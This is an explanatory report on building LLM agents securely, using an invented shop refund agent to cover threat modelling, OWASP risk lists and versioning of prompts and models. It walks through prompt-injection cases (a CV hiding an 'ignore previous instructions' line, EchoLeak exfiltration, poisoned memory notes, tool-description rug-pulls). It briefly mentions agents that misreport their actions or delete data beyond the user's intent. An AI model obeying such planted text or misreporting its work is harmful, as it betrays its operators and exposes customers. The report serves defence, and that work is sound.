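# Secure software development for LLM agent systems

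## What an LLM agent system is made of and how secure development works

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short fragment (a token) at a time, and it produces only text. An LLM agent system joins at least one such model to ordinary software that lets it look things up, change records, send messages or spend money. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same two parts, a generative model and scaffolding software that gives it tools for taking actions at its own discretion. The ability to act raises the stakes. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its reply to NIST that a manipulated agent takes a bad action, rather than producing a bad answer as a manipulated chatbot does.

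This report is about how to build an agent securely. Using agents to secure other software, for instance to find bugs in it, is a separate subject. NIST also told respondents that it did not want comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

### One request through a refund agent

Suppose a shop runs an agent that reads customer emails and issues refunds. The shop is invented, though the use is ordinary enough that OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4821 arrived cracked and that she would like her money back. Her message goes to the scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model. (Some vendors call it the harness.)

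The scaffold begins by building one long text. It starts with the system prompt, in which the shop's developers describe the agent's task and the refund policy. Descriptions of the tools follow. A tool is a function that the model can ask the scaffold to call, and this agent has three, which look up an order, issue a refund and send a reply. Each description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on when to use it, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments it accepts. The descriptions also become part of the text. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, where they use up part of the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once. The scaffold then adds what it finds about this customer in memory, which is stored text or state that an agent reads back in later runs. The customer's email comes last.

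From this input, the model produces a structured request containing the name of the order-lookup tool and the number 4821. The request alone does nothing in the shop's systems. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The scaffold takes the number from the request, queries the order database and sends the model the original input together with the model's request and the database's answer. With the price and delivery date now in its input, the model outputs a call to the refund tool for £40. The scaffold passes the call to the payment company, which issues the refund. The system sends the reply in another round. The loop ends when the model's output contains no further tool call, and the scaffold may then save a note for next time.

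The model retains nothing between rounds, so the scaffold keeps the record and resends it each time. Program code can check the model's request before executing it, and can refuse it. The shop's program can compare the £40 with what the customer paid. OpenAI also recommends removing any argument that the program already knows. In its example, the refund function takes no order number because the code fills it in, so the model cannot choose the wrong order. The shop cannot always check a request first, however, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the shop's program usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

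Bigger agents have more parts, many of them from outside suppliers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced the protocol in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The payment company could publish a refund tool on an MCP server, and the shop could use it without writing its own. The protocol calls the shop's application a host. The host opens a separate client for each server and is responsible for permissions and user consent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A skill or plugin is an installable package of instructions, code or both that extends an agent. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, is a text file of standing instructions for an agent. Some systems also contain several agents that hand work to one another.

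The execution environment surrounds the other components. It is the machine or container where the agent's actions take place, with its limits on files and network traffic. Anthropic lists it as the last of four layers, after the model, the tools and the harness, and argues that the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure does more than the model does. The argument holds even though Anthropic sells models and so has an interest in emphasizing the layers its customers build. The same wrong output does far less harm if the agent can refund only £40 than if it can empty the account.

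### Development as a cycle

Teams that run online services usually write the software, operate it and keep changing it, an approach called DevOps. An automated pipeline builds, tests and releases each change. DevSecOps adds security checks to every one of these stages. NIST calls this "shifting left" because, on a chart that runs from left to right, security work moves from the end towards the beginning.

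NIST's *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), which is open for public comment until 9 November 2026, includes a reference model with seven phases: Plan, Develop, Build, Test, Release, Deploy and Operate. SecureWorld, a trade publication, gives a one-line description of the security work in each phase. The refund agent's cycle below combines deployment with release and treats patching as a separate stage.

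- Plan: developers, operators and security staff agree on what the agent must never do, such as pay out more than the price of the order.
- Code: colleagues review each change, and approved tools scan it for known kinds of mistake.
- Build: the pipeline turns source code into something a server can run, and security adds an analysis of what went into it.
- Test: automated tests try the security requirements alongside the ordinary functions, in a throwaway environment with no real customer's money in it.
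- Release: the pipeline packages the tested version and puts it into service, with a signature that lets the server confirm that nobody swapped it on the way.
- Operate: logs and alerts tell staff when the pattern of refunds starts to look odd.
- Patch: the team repairs the faults that turn up, and an urgent repair still goes through the earlier checks before it reaches customers.

The scheme suits a program that behaves the same way each time and whose developers specified its behaviour in code they can inspect and repair. An agent only partly fits this description.

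### Where agents differ from other software

Text can change what an agent does just as code can. If somebody edits the refund policy in the system prompt from "items that arrive damaged" to "items the customer is unhappy with", the shop pays out more money without any change to its code. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. Memory is text too, and Anthropic notes that an agent can save a mistaken inference and treat it as settled from then on, even without an attacker. Much of this text is kept outside the repository where a team reviews its code, and some of it, like the customer's email, comes from strangers.

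The same input can also lead to different actions. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. The wording therefore varies from run to run, and occasionally the action does too. According to ASD's ACSC, identical prompts can also lead to different actions because the rest of the context window or the state of the outside world has changed.

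This makes a passed test weaker evidence that the agent works. If the refund agent mishandles a certain kind of email once in a hundred runs, a single test will miss the fault 99 times out of 100, and twenty runs in a row will all pass about 82 per cent of the time. A shop that receives a thousand such emails can still expect around ten wrong outcomes. BSA, a software trade association, told NIST that non-deterministic behaviour makes agents difficult to control with rule-based security controls, Cybersecurity Dive reported. This is true of the model's choice of action, which no rule can predict, but less true of what happens afterwards. For example, a check in the scaffold that rejects any refund above the price paid works on every run, because the scaffold is ordinary code.

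Part of the system's behaviour comes from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how likely the model is to produce each continuation. The shop in the example probably rents its model from a provider and can neither inspect nor edit the weights. They affect even routine tool calls. Anthropic publishes its own schemas for common operations such as running shell commands, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with those exact schemas, so the model calls these tools more reliably than a customer's own tool that does the same job. Changing the model may therefore change how the system behaves even if the scaffold stays the same. NIST treats upstream model developers and downstream providers of agent systems as separate parties, and asked what documentation developers could supply to help providers judge their risks. Owning the weights would give the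 shop only limited help, because nobody can read a refund policy from them the way a programmer reads source code. This is one reason fixes to models are hard to confirm.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can exploit all of this through prompt injection, in which a model follows text planted in an agent's input as if the agent's operator had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's system uses a model to assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model does so, even though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection,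 and any agent that reads emails, web pages or documents from outsiders is vulnerable to it.

Web developers tend to recognise the pattern because it resembles SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type SQL that the database will execute. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats that text as a value whatever it contains.

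David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the resemblance misleads people into expecting a similar fix. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so there is a boundary to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so the shop's refund policy and the customer's email arrive in the same sequence and go through the same calculation. Developers can mark the email as data, or pick a model whose training favours the operator's instructions. Both measures make injection harder, but they only shift the probabilities and don't create a boundary. Filters that look for known phrases are even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording the sentence.

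He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models work, so it might not apply to a different design. The companies that build the models agree with him about current models, although they would gain most from saying otherwise. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls prompt injection "a currently unsolved weakness", and Anthropic concedes that an agent cannot reliably tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

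David C replaces the SQL comparison with an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. He says an LLM is inherently confusable, so developers should limit what a confused one can do. They should assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use every tool it has. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges.

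The rule is hard to apply to the refund agent, which has to read mail from strangers and then move money. A general refund tool would break the rule. A tool that can only refund the sender's own order, at the price paid and within the shop's policy, comes close to satisfying it, because a planted instruction could at most produce a refund that the customer could have claimed anyway. This only works if code outside the model establishes who the sender is and whether the order qualifies. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C advises that it may not be a good use for an LLM.

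### How much of the old practice carries over

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* counts more than 80 substantive replies to NIST's request for comments, which closed in March 2026. NIST released its official digest, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), in May as NIST AI 800-5. It reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring novel security threats and that these concerns hold back adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that the fundamental principles and practices of cybersecurity remain relevant but will need to be adapted.

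This finding reflects the opinions of respondents who chose themselves, including companies that sell agents and their trade associations, and agreement that a practice remains relevant does not measure how well it works. Still, the government agencies behind ASD's ACSC's guidance came to much the same view. They reasoned that AI systems run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT, so their security belongs inside the established frameworks. A stolen password to the shop's payment account does the same damage whether or not a model also uses the account.

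The need for adaptation is clearest when there is no attacker. Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the messages that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes everything that fits either. It had permission to delete emails, and no component malfunctioned. NIST's standard definition of a cybersecurity incident depends on whether an event occurs "without lawful authority", and its guidance on detection focuses on intruders and stolen credentials. A team that strictly followed both would have no incident to report.

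## Listing what has to be protected

A team has to decide in advance what must not happen in its own system, because if it looks only for intruders, it will miss an agent that deletes the wrong emails with full permission. Developers do this by threat modelling, which OWASP's *Threat modeling* defines as a structured approach to identifying and prioritising potential threats. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. Threat modelling comes before choosing controls, because a team that starts by buying a filter cannot tell which threat the filter reduces.

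Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it did the job well. He prefers "working on" to "building" because a team can then examine the part it is changing instead of the whole product. He is also wary of ever larger diagrams because they lower the share of findings a team can act on. Keeping the scope this narrow is harder with agents. A tool that reads orders and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, so a team that adds one tool has to examine what it makes possible in combination with the others.

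### The refund agent's assets

Suppose the shop rents the refund agent's model, wrote the scaffold itself, and uses a refund tool on the payment company's MCP server. The agent's memory holds short notes, such as "cracked kettle in March, refunded £40".

An inventory lists everything whose loss or alteration would hurt the shop or its customers. Security staff usually describe the harm in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means only the right people can read something, integrity means only the right people can change it, and availability means it works when someone needs it.

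| Asset | Who can write to it | What an attacker gains | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint (the address to which the scaffold sends the model's input) | The provider; shop staff who choose the model and address | Every email and order, by redirecting the calls; a halt to refunds, by flooding it | Confidentiality, availability |
| API keys | Administrators; the companies that issue the keys | Model use at the shop's expense, or refunds that bypass the scaffold | Confidentiality |
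| Scaffold | Developers; suppliers of its code libraries | Removal of the check on refund amounts | Integrity |
| Prompts | Developers; managers who edit the refund policy | A looser policy for every customer | Integrity |
| Tool servers | Developers; the payment company | False order data, or text that steers the model | Integrity |
| Memory | The agent, and through it anyone who emails the shop | Influence over later cases; details of past ones | Integrity, confidentiality |
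| Logs | The scaffold; administrators | Many customers' emails in one place, or a way to erase traces | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Pipeline | Developers; suppliers of build tools | Their own code in the next release | Integrity |
| Training data | Staff who select and label past cases; customers whose emails are among them | Lasting influence on a model; copies of the emails | Integrity, confidentiality |
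| Model weights | The provider, or the shop if it trains or hosts a model | A copy of the model, or an altered one in its place | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Evaluation environment | Testers; developers of the scoring code | A pass for a faulty release; any live keys left there | Integrity, confidentiality |

The second column is unusual because strangers' words reach the memory, the logs and perhaps the training data during normal business, without anyone breaking in. The prompts have no entry for confidentiality because the shop should not rely on keeping them secret. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover system prompts, tool schemas and other hidden context, and to keep passwords and tokens out of them.

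The inventory also shows where the shop needs access controls, and its outside components are a first draft of a bill of materials.

### Following the data

Developers draw a data flow diagram to show how an attacker could get from one asset to another, which a list of assets does not show. The Open University's *What is Threat Modeling?* describes the diagram as a picture of where data comes from, what processes it, where the system stores it and where it goes. The diagram also marks trust boundaries, the lines between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Data that crosses a boundary may need checking before anything acts on it, according to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*.

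In most programs, the code determines the arrows in the diagram. In an agent, the model chooses which tool to call next, so the diagram needs every arrow that the tools permit, including those the developers never expect the agent to use. Microsoft similarly advises teams building AI systems to consider a range of likely behaviour, as well as rare outcomes with a high impact, rather than one predictable path.

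For the refund agent the main flows are these:

- Customer's email to model: untrusted text enters.
- Order database to model: private data enters. If an order record includes a delivery note that the customer typed, untrusted text enters here as well.
- Memory to model: the notes contain private details, and their wording may come from earlier emails.
- Payment company's server to model: tool descriptions and results enter from an outside supplier.
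- Model to refund tool: an action leaves the system, and money with it.
- Model to reply tool: an action leaves the system, and may carry private data out.
- Model to memory: nothing leaves yet, but the text comes back in a later run.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives developers a simple test for such a diagram. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, warns that an attacker can easily steal data through any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. GitHub's official MCP server had all three features. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private repositories and publish what it found there in a pull request. Willison lists more than a dozen products with similar flaws and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the channel that could send data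 out.

His test concerns stolen data, so it does not quite cover a refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens it by limiting an agent to at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval.

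The refund agent has all three, and three paths through the diagram combine them. On the reply path, an email gets the model to look up someone else's order and include the address in its answer. The refund path runs from the email through the order record to a payment the customer is not due. On the memory path, an email leads the agent to save a false note, such as "managers have approved refunds without photos", which affects another customer's case a week later. Meta counts a fresh context window as a new session, but starting one does not break this path, because the scaffold reloads the note.

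Meta's example of an email assistant shows how to remove each property. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without real private data, or send nothing until a person has checked the draft. A shop cannot limit its mail to trusted senders, and it cannot judge a claim without seeing the order. It therefore has to restrict the agent's outgoing actions, though it can also narrow what the agent reads. If the lookup tool returns only the sender's own orders, the reply cannot reveal anyone else's data. If the scaffold loads only notes about the same customer, a false note cannot affect other customers.

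An attack can begin with a supplier as well as with an email. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies describe an agent that sorts support tickets and includes a third-party scheduling component. The organisation gives this component broad access at start-up and does not check its later requests. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent still relies on the old permissions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is a reason to mark both suppliers and customers as entry points on the diagram.

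### Ranking what can go wrong

The shop cannot deal with every threat at once. A common way to rank threats is to multiply how often each is likely to succeed by the damage it would do each time. The numbers in the table below are invented, and the last column assumes that a staff member must approve any refund above £100.

| Threat | Successes a year | Damage each time | Expected yearly loss | With approval above £100 |
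|---|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction wins a large refund that is not due | 6 | £1,000 | £6,000 | £1,500 |
| A reply reveals another customer's orders | 0.2 | £20,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| A false note in memory causes 200 undue refunds of £25 | 0.5 | £5,000 | £2,500 | £2,500 |

Requiring staff approval moves the large refund from the top of the list to the bottom. Suppose that staff stop nine large refunds in ten, which cuts the loss from £6,000 to £600. Some attackers learn the limit and obtain ten refunds of £90 instead, which adds £900 and brings the total to £1,500. The losses from the other two threats don't change, since a leak involves no refund and £25 is below the limit. The shop should therefore work on the leak next.

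The result depends heavily on guesses. If a leak cost more than £30,000, it would rank first from the start. The figure of nine in ten may also be too optimistic. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of a finance employee who approves a fraudulent payment because an AI assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements, although a poisoned memory entry has influenced the check. An employee who sees only the agent's summary is exposed to the same attack as the agent, so the approval screen should show the order record itself.

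Likelihood is also hard to estimate because attackers try again. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who sent twenty different emails would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

Once the shop has a ranking, it can answer Shostack's third question by reducing a risk, removing it by dropping a feature such as memory, transferring it through insurance, or accepting it. ASD's ACSC is stricter, and says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can pay out £1,000 unsupervised is hard to describe as low-risk. One with a low payment limit and access to only one customer's orders comes closer to meeting the guidance, though it still handles personal data.

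### Using the OWASP lists

A team working from its own diagram will overlook threats it has never encountered. Two OWASP lists help teams find them. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the Top 10 for LLM Applications treats the model as a component inside an application, while the Top 10 for Agentic Applications treats it as an actor with tools and memory. OWASP says neither list is complete on its own.

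*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduced in December, ties most of its entries to incidents. One was EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made Microsoft's Copilot send out private data. In a variant that Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker plants an instruction in an email thread, and Copilot forwards earlier messages and attachments when the user asks only for a summary. The refund agent's replies could leak data in the same way.

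The shop can take each entry in turn and look for a place on its diagram where the risk could arise:

| Entry on the agentic list | Where it could arise in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Emails, delivery notes and tool results that replace the task |
| Tool misuse | Permitted refunds, repeated across many orders |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A refund tool that uses the shop's authority whoever wrote the email |
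| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A changed description on the payment company's server |
| Unexpected code execution | Nowhere at present, since no tool runs code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False notes about past cases or policy |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Nowhere, while there is only one agent |
| Cascading failures | One wrong price that leads to hundreds of wrong refunds |
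| Human-agent trust exploitation | Staff who approve refunds from the agent's summary |
| Rogue agents | Refunds that nobody requested, or false reports of what the agent did |

The "nowhere" rows are still useful because they identify the questions to reopen if the shop adds a tool or a second agent. *Every Component Passed Review*, a slide deck from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, presents the list the same way, as a threat library to use beside a data flow diagram.

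The LLM list that OWASP (2026) released in August ranks prompt injection first, followed by sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data or model poisoning. Unbounded consumption, misinformation and the exposure of hidden context come next. The last two are weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (lists of numbers that let a system search text by meaning) and improper handling of the model's output. Some of these risks involve harms that the three-part tests leave out. Unbounded consumption means excessive use of computing or paid services. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. A confusing email could therefore run up the shop's bill even if nothing is stolen. Misinformation would include a reply that promises a refund the agent never issued.

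The 2026 ranking is the first to use incident data. OWASP's project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automated classifiers found that 6,639 of them (86 per cent) had enough detail to sort. The project then combined these results with a vote by practitioners. ReversingLabs reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the total and the incidents for one-quarter, so that one noisy year of data could not override practitioners' judgement.

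The practitioner vote and the incident data disagreed sharply in places. Practitioners put prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on raw incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count could also be low because the risk is small or because victims rarely report it. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incidents, and it finished seventh, so weighting the two sources differently would have changed the list.

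Even a perfect ranking would describe applications in general. Improper output handling ranks last of ten in 2026, but it now includes programs that automatically fetch images or other resources named in a model's output. If the shop's support dashboard does this, a planted instruction could make the model put a customer's address into an image link, and fetching the image would send the address to an attacker's server. The risk could therefore be serious for the shop despite its low rank. The shop also needs its own diagram to record details that a general list can't include, such as its £100 limit and the fact that its memory mixes information from different customers.

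### Rented models and models of one's own

A shop that calls a hosted model has to protect its API key, its account settings and the data it sends. The provider protects the weights and the original training data, which saves the shop work, but the shop has little way to check how well the provider protects them. Each customer email crosses a trust boundary when it goes to the provider, and refunds stop if the provider's service goes down.

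If the shop runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, on its own machines, the emails can stay within its own systems. The shop then has to protect those machines and keep the weights intact. Altered weights are a serious risk, and so are altered adapters, which are small files that adjust a model's behaviour. OWASP counts both weights and adapters as part of the supply chain. Theft of the weights matters little because the thief could have downloaded them anyway.

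If the shop fine-tunes the model, meaning that it continues the training on past refund cases, it also has to protect those cases, the machines that run the training and the tests used to decide whether the result is fit to use. An attack on the training system can affect every later conversation. Keeping the weights confidential becomes important again, since a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, and these passages came from customers.

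The division is less clear for an agent with memory. Sotiropoulos notes that the industry increasingly uses memory to adapt agents without retraining them, which moves risks like those of fine-tuning from controlled training pipelines into live systems. The shop that rents its model may never run a training job, but a false note saved in the agent's memory can change how it handles refunds the next day, with no review or release test in between.

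## Versioning prompts, models and settings together with the code

Like its memory, the refund agent's prompt, default settings and tool descriptions can change without anyone reviewing the changes. Programmers deal with this problem in source code by using version control, usually a program called Git. A developer saves each finished change as a commit, which records the state of every file in the project, her name, the date and a message explaining what she did.

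The commits form a history. A colleague can compare the old and new lines (a diff) before approving or rejecting a change to the main version. If refunds go wrong on Tuesday, the team can list what changed on Monday, ask whoever changed it, and return to the previous commit. Anyone who builds a given commit with the same tools gets practically the same program.

An agent's behavior depends on parts that a code commit may not record. For example, a shop's commit covers its agent's scaffold, but managers may edit the prompt in a web console, the payment company's server supplies the refund tool's description, and the model runs on the provider's machines. A developer who restores last month's commit gets last month's scaffold with today's prompt, tools and model.

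Even a company that controls all of these parts can lose track of them. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, a coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The first lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before answering. The second contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The third added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of replies. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a general decline. At first, neither staff use nor internal tests reproduced the faults. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, so a company using the kit could have been affected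 without changing its own prompt.

### The release manifest

A release manifest is a versioned record of everything that determines one release's behaviour. It can be a short text file that the pipeline writes for each release and stores in the repository. Long items such as prompts are recorded as hashes, which are short strings that a standard calculation produces from a file's contents. Changing a single comma in the file changes its hash.

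Suppose the shop has also given the agent a search over its help articles. The manifest for release 41, with the hashes shortened, might contain these entries:

| Entry | Value in release 41 | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | `7c1e9a4` | The scaffold, including its check on refund amounts |
| System prompt | `refund.md`, hash `b20f` | The task and the refund policy |
| Model identifier | `supplier-large-2026-06-12` | The version of the model that chooses the actions |
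| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.2, medium reasoning effort, at most 1,000 output tokens | How much answers vary and how long the model reasons |
| Tool schemas | Lookup `51aa`, refund `e83d`, reply `09c7` | The names, descriptions and arguments that the model receives |
| Permission policy | `limits.yaml`, hash `4d16` | The £100 approval limit and the rule that limits lookups to the sender's own orders |
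| Retrieval index | `help-articles-2026-09-28` | The articles that the scaffold can search and add to the input |
| Test set | `refund-tests-17`, 400 emails | The cases that this release passed |

Temperature is a number that controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. The retrieval index is a searchable copy of the help articles. Its entry should also identify the program that built it, since an index built by a different program may return different passages from the same articles. The test set does not affect the agent's behaviour, but it belongs in the manifest because a pass on 400 emails means little if readers cannot find out which emails were used.

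With the manifest, a developer can recreate the conditions of a release, but not each answer, because the software still picks tokens at random. To explain a particular refund, the shop also needs a log of the input and output, with the release number attached. It could then match a disputed refund to the policy wording that the model received. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) uses version histories in a similar way, matching commits by coding agents to the version of the instruction file in force at the time. It covers 10,763 commits, 676 versions and 307 repositories.

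*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes a similar scheme. An installer calculates the hash of each agent definition and stops if it differs from the registered one. In tests, it stopped for all ten files that Madatha had deliberately altered. As Madatha points out, this only confirms that a hash check detects a changed hash, and he has not yet measured whether the scheme helps developers.

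### Reviewing a one-line edit

Suppose a courier strike delays the shop's parcels, and the head of customer service wants to refund late deliveries until the end of October. She changes "Refund items that arrive damaged" to "Refund items that arrive damaged or late" in the prompt file and proposes the edit in the repository. The proposal shows both versions of the line, gives the strike as the reason and names her as the owner.

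On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file lists who must approve changes to each file. For the prompt, it names one developer and one person from finance. The finance reviewer asks how late a parcel has to be, and the wording becomes "more than five days late". The developer adds some emails about late parcels to the test set. After both approve, the pipeline runs the tests and writes the manifest for release 42, which lists the new code commit, prompt hash and test-set version.

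OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* recommends reviewing changes to instruction files as strictly as changes to the pipeline, requiring explicit approval for them, and running automatic checks that flag any edit. It also advises against letting an agent modify its own instruction files without a developer's approval.

A review process does little if people can bypass it. In February 2025, an employee of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, changed its prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, according to a cofounder's post quoted by Fortune (2025). The new line instructed Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users, who could read the prompt, noticed the line and complained, and xAI removed it. Three months later, somebody altered the prompt again to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process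 for prompt changes by then, but the change circumvented it, according to a company statement reproduced by VentureBeat. The company then began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

Publishing prompts helps outsiders find a bad change, but only after it has been made. A company can block unapproved changes by having its server load a prompt only if the prompt's hash appears in an approved manifest. An employee who can edit the prompt file then cannot deploy the edit alone, as long as very few people can switch the check off.

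Reviewers will still approve some harmful edits, because the effect of a sentence on a model is hard to predict from reading it. Anthropic tested the line about reply length in Claude Code's system prompt internally for several weeks and saw no drop in the chosen evaluations. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop for two models. The company withdrew the line four days after releasing it, and now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to that prompt. The shop could do the same on a small scale by testing the agent with and without each new line.

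A tool description needs review too, even when a supplier writes it. OWASP warns of the "rug-pull", in which a tool's definition changes after a customer has approved it, and recommends keeping a snapshot for comparison. Suppose the payment company adds "Use this tool whenever a customer asks for money back" to the refund tool's description. At its next start, the scaffold fetches the description, finds that its hash differs from the one in the manifest and switches the tool off. A small program opens a proposed change showing both texts and assigns it to the developer who looks after the payment connection. Staff handle refunds by hand until she decides. The scaffold could keep giving the model the old description instead, but that would be risky if the company had also changed what the tool does.

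### When the running agent differs from its manifest

Configuration management means declaring the desired settings in files and regularly comparing them with those of the running system. Any difference is called drift. Some programs only report drift, while others also restore the declared settings.

Suppose a nightly comparison finds that the refund agent matches release 41 in every entry except the permission policy, where the approval limit is £250 instead of £100. The admin page's log shows that a support manager raised the limit at 14:10 on Saturday to clear a queue of customers waiting for approval. The alert went out early on Sunday, but nobody read it until 09:00 on Monday. By then the agent had issued 37 refunds between £100 and £250, worth £5,920 in total, without human approval.

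The developers first restore the £100 limit. Staff then check the 37 refunds against the order records. If the old limit is too low for weekends, the manager can propose a higher one as a reviewed change. Going back to an earlier commit would not have helped, because the code was correct.

Comparing the files on the server would not have revealed the problem, because the admin page saved the new limit in a database and the scaffold gave the database priority over the file. The checking program therefore has to query the scaffold for the limit it is applying, hash the prompt in a recent request, and read the model identifier in the provider's reply.

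The checker also needs a copy of the manifest that an attacker on the server cannot rewrite. Madatha's design stamps its list of installed files with a secret key, but by default it keeps the key on the same machine, where any program running under the same user account could read it and forge the stamp. He describes the stamp as protection against accidents rather than attackers. The shop's checker can avoid this weakness by running on a different machine and reading the manifest from the repository.

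Drift detection has to compare prompts exactly. Madatha also measures drift by dividing the number of distinct words that two versions share by the total number of distinct words in both, and rates a score of 0.80 or more as low risk. Suppose someone loosens the refund policy in a prompt of 200 distinct words from "items that arrive damaged" to "items the customer is unhappy with". If "arrive" and "damaged" disappear and only "unhappy" is new, the score is 198 divided by 201, or about 0.985. The edit that costs the shop most would count as low risk. Madatha acknowledges that the measure can miss small insertions and that he has not calibrated its thresholds. The score could help staff sort a long list of changes, but they should use a hash to check whether anything has changed.

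This kind of comparison would not have caught the three faults in Claude Code, because they were all part of official releases. A matching manifest confirms only that the shop is running what it approved.

### What studies of real repositories have found

The most relevant evidence for the refund agent concerns prompts inside application code. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,262 prompt changes from 243 Python projects on GitHub, up to August 2024. Only 204 of the 931 commit messages (21.9 per cent) mentioned the prompt, and 142 of those were as vague as "Update prompts". The other 62, about one in fifteen of all the messages, described the change specifically. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the messages, but most messages lacked the prompt history that version control should provide.

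Tafreshipour and colleagues also confirmed 15 changes that made a prompt contradict itself. In one project, a developer replaced "Buy some movies" with "Watch some movies" but left the action tag for buying in place. A similar mistake in the refund agent could cost money with every email, for example if a developer changed the policy to offer replacements but left in the instruction to call the refund tool.

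The same researchers then tried to run prompts from before and after a documented change. They managed it in only 7 of 101 projects, because the others had no suitable test cases or depended on data available only when the program was running. The model's answers changed as intended in four projects, did not change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt edits work, but the 94 failures suggest that most of these teams could not have tested a prompt edit either. The data predate most current agents, and commercial teams may do better.

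Studies differ on how often instruction files for coding agents are edited after they are created. Madatha examined 10,008 public repositories and found 6,145 agent configuration files, 58 per cent of which had only one commit, compared with 14 per cent of the files that configure automated pipelines. Part of the gap is due to age, since the median agent file was 4 months old and the median pipeline file 17 months. Adjusted for age, agent files had 0.4 commits a month and pipeline files 0.6. In contrast, Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found instruction files in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular repositories, and 81.8 per cent of the projects with a file had edited it after creating it. The result in *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) falls between these, with 59 to 67 per cent of 2,303 files having several commits, depending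 on the coding agent.

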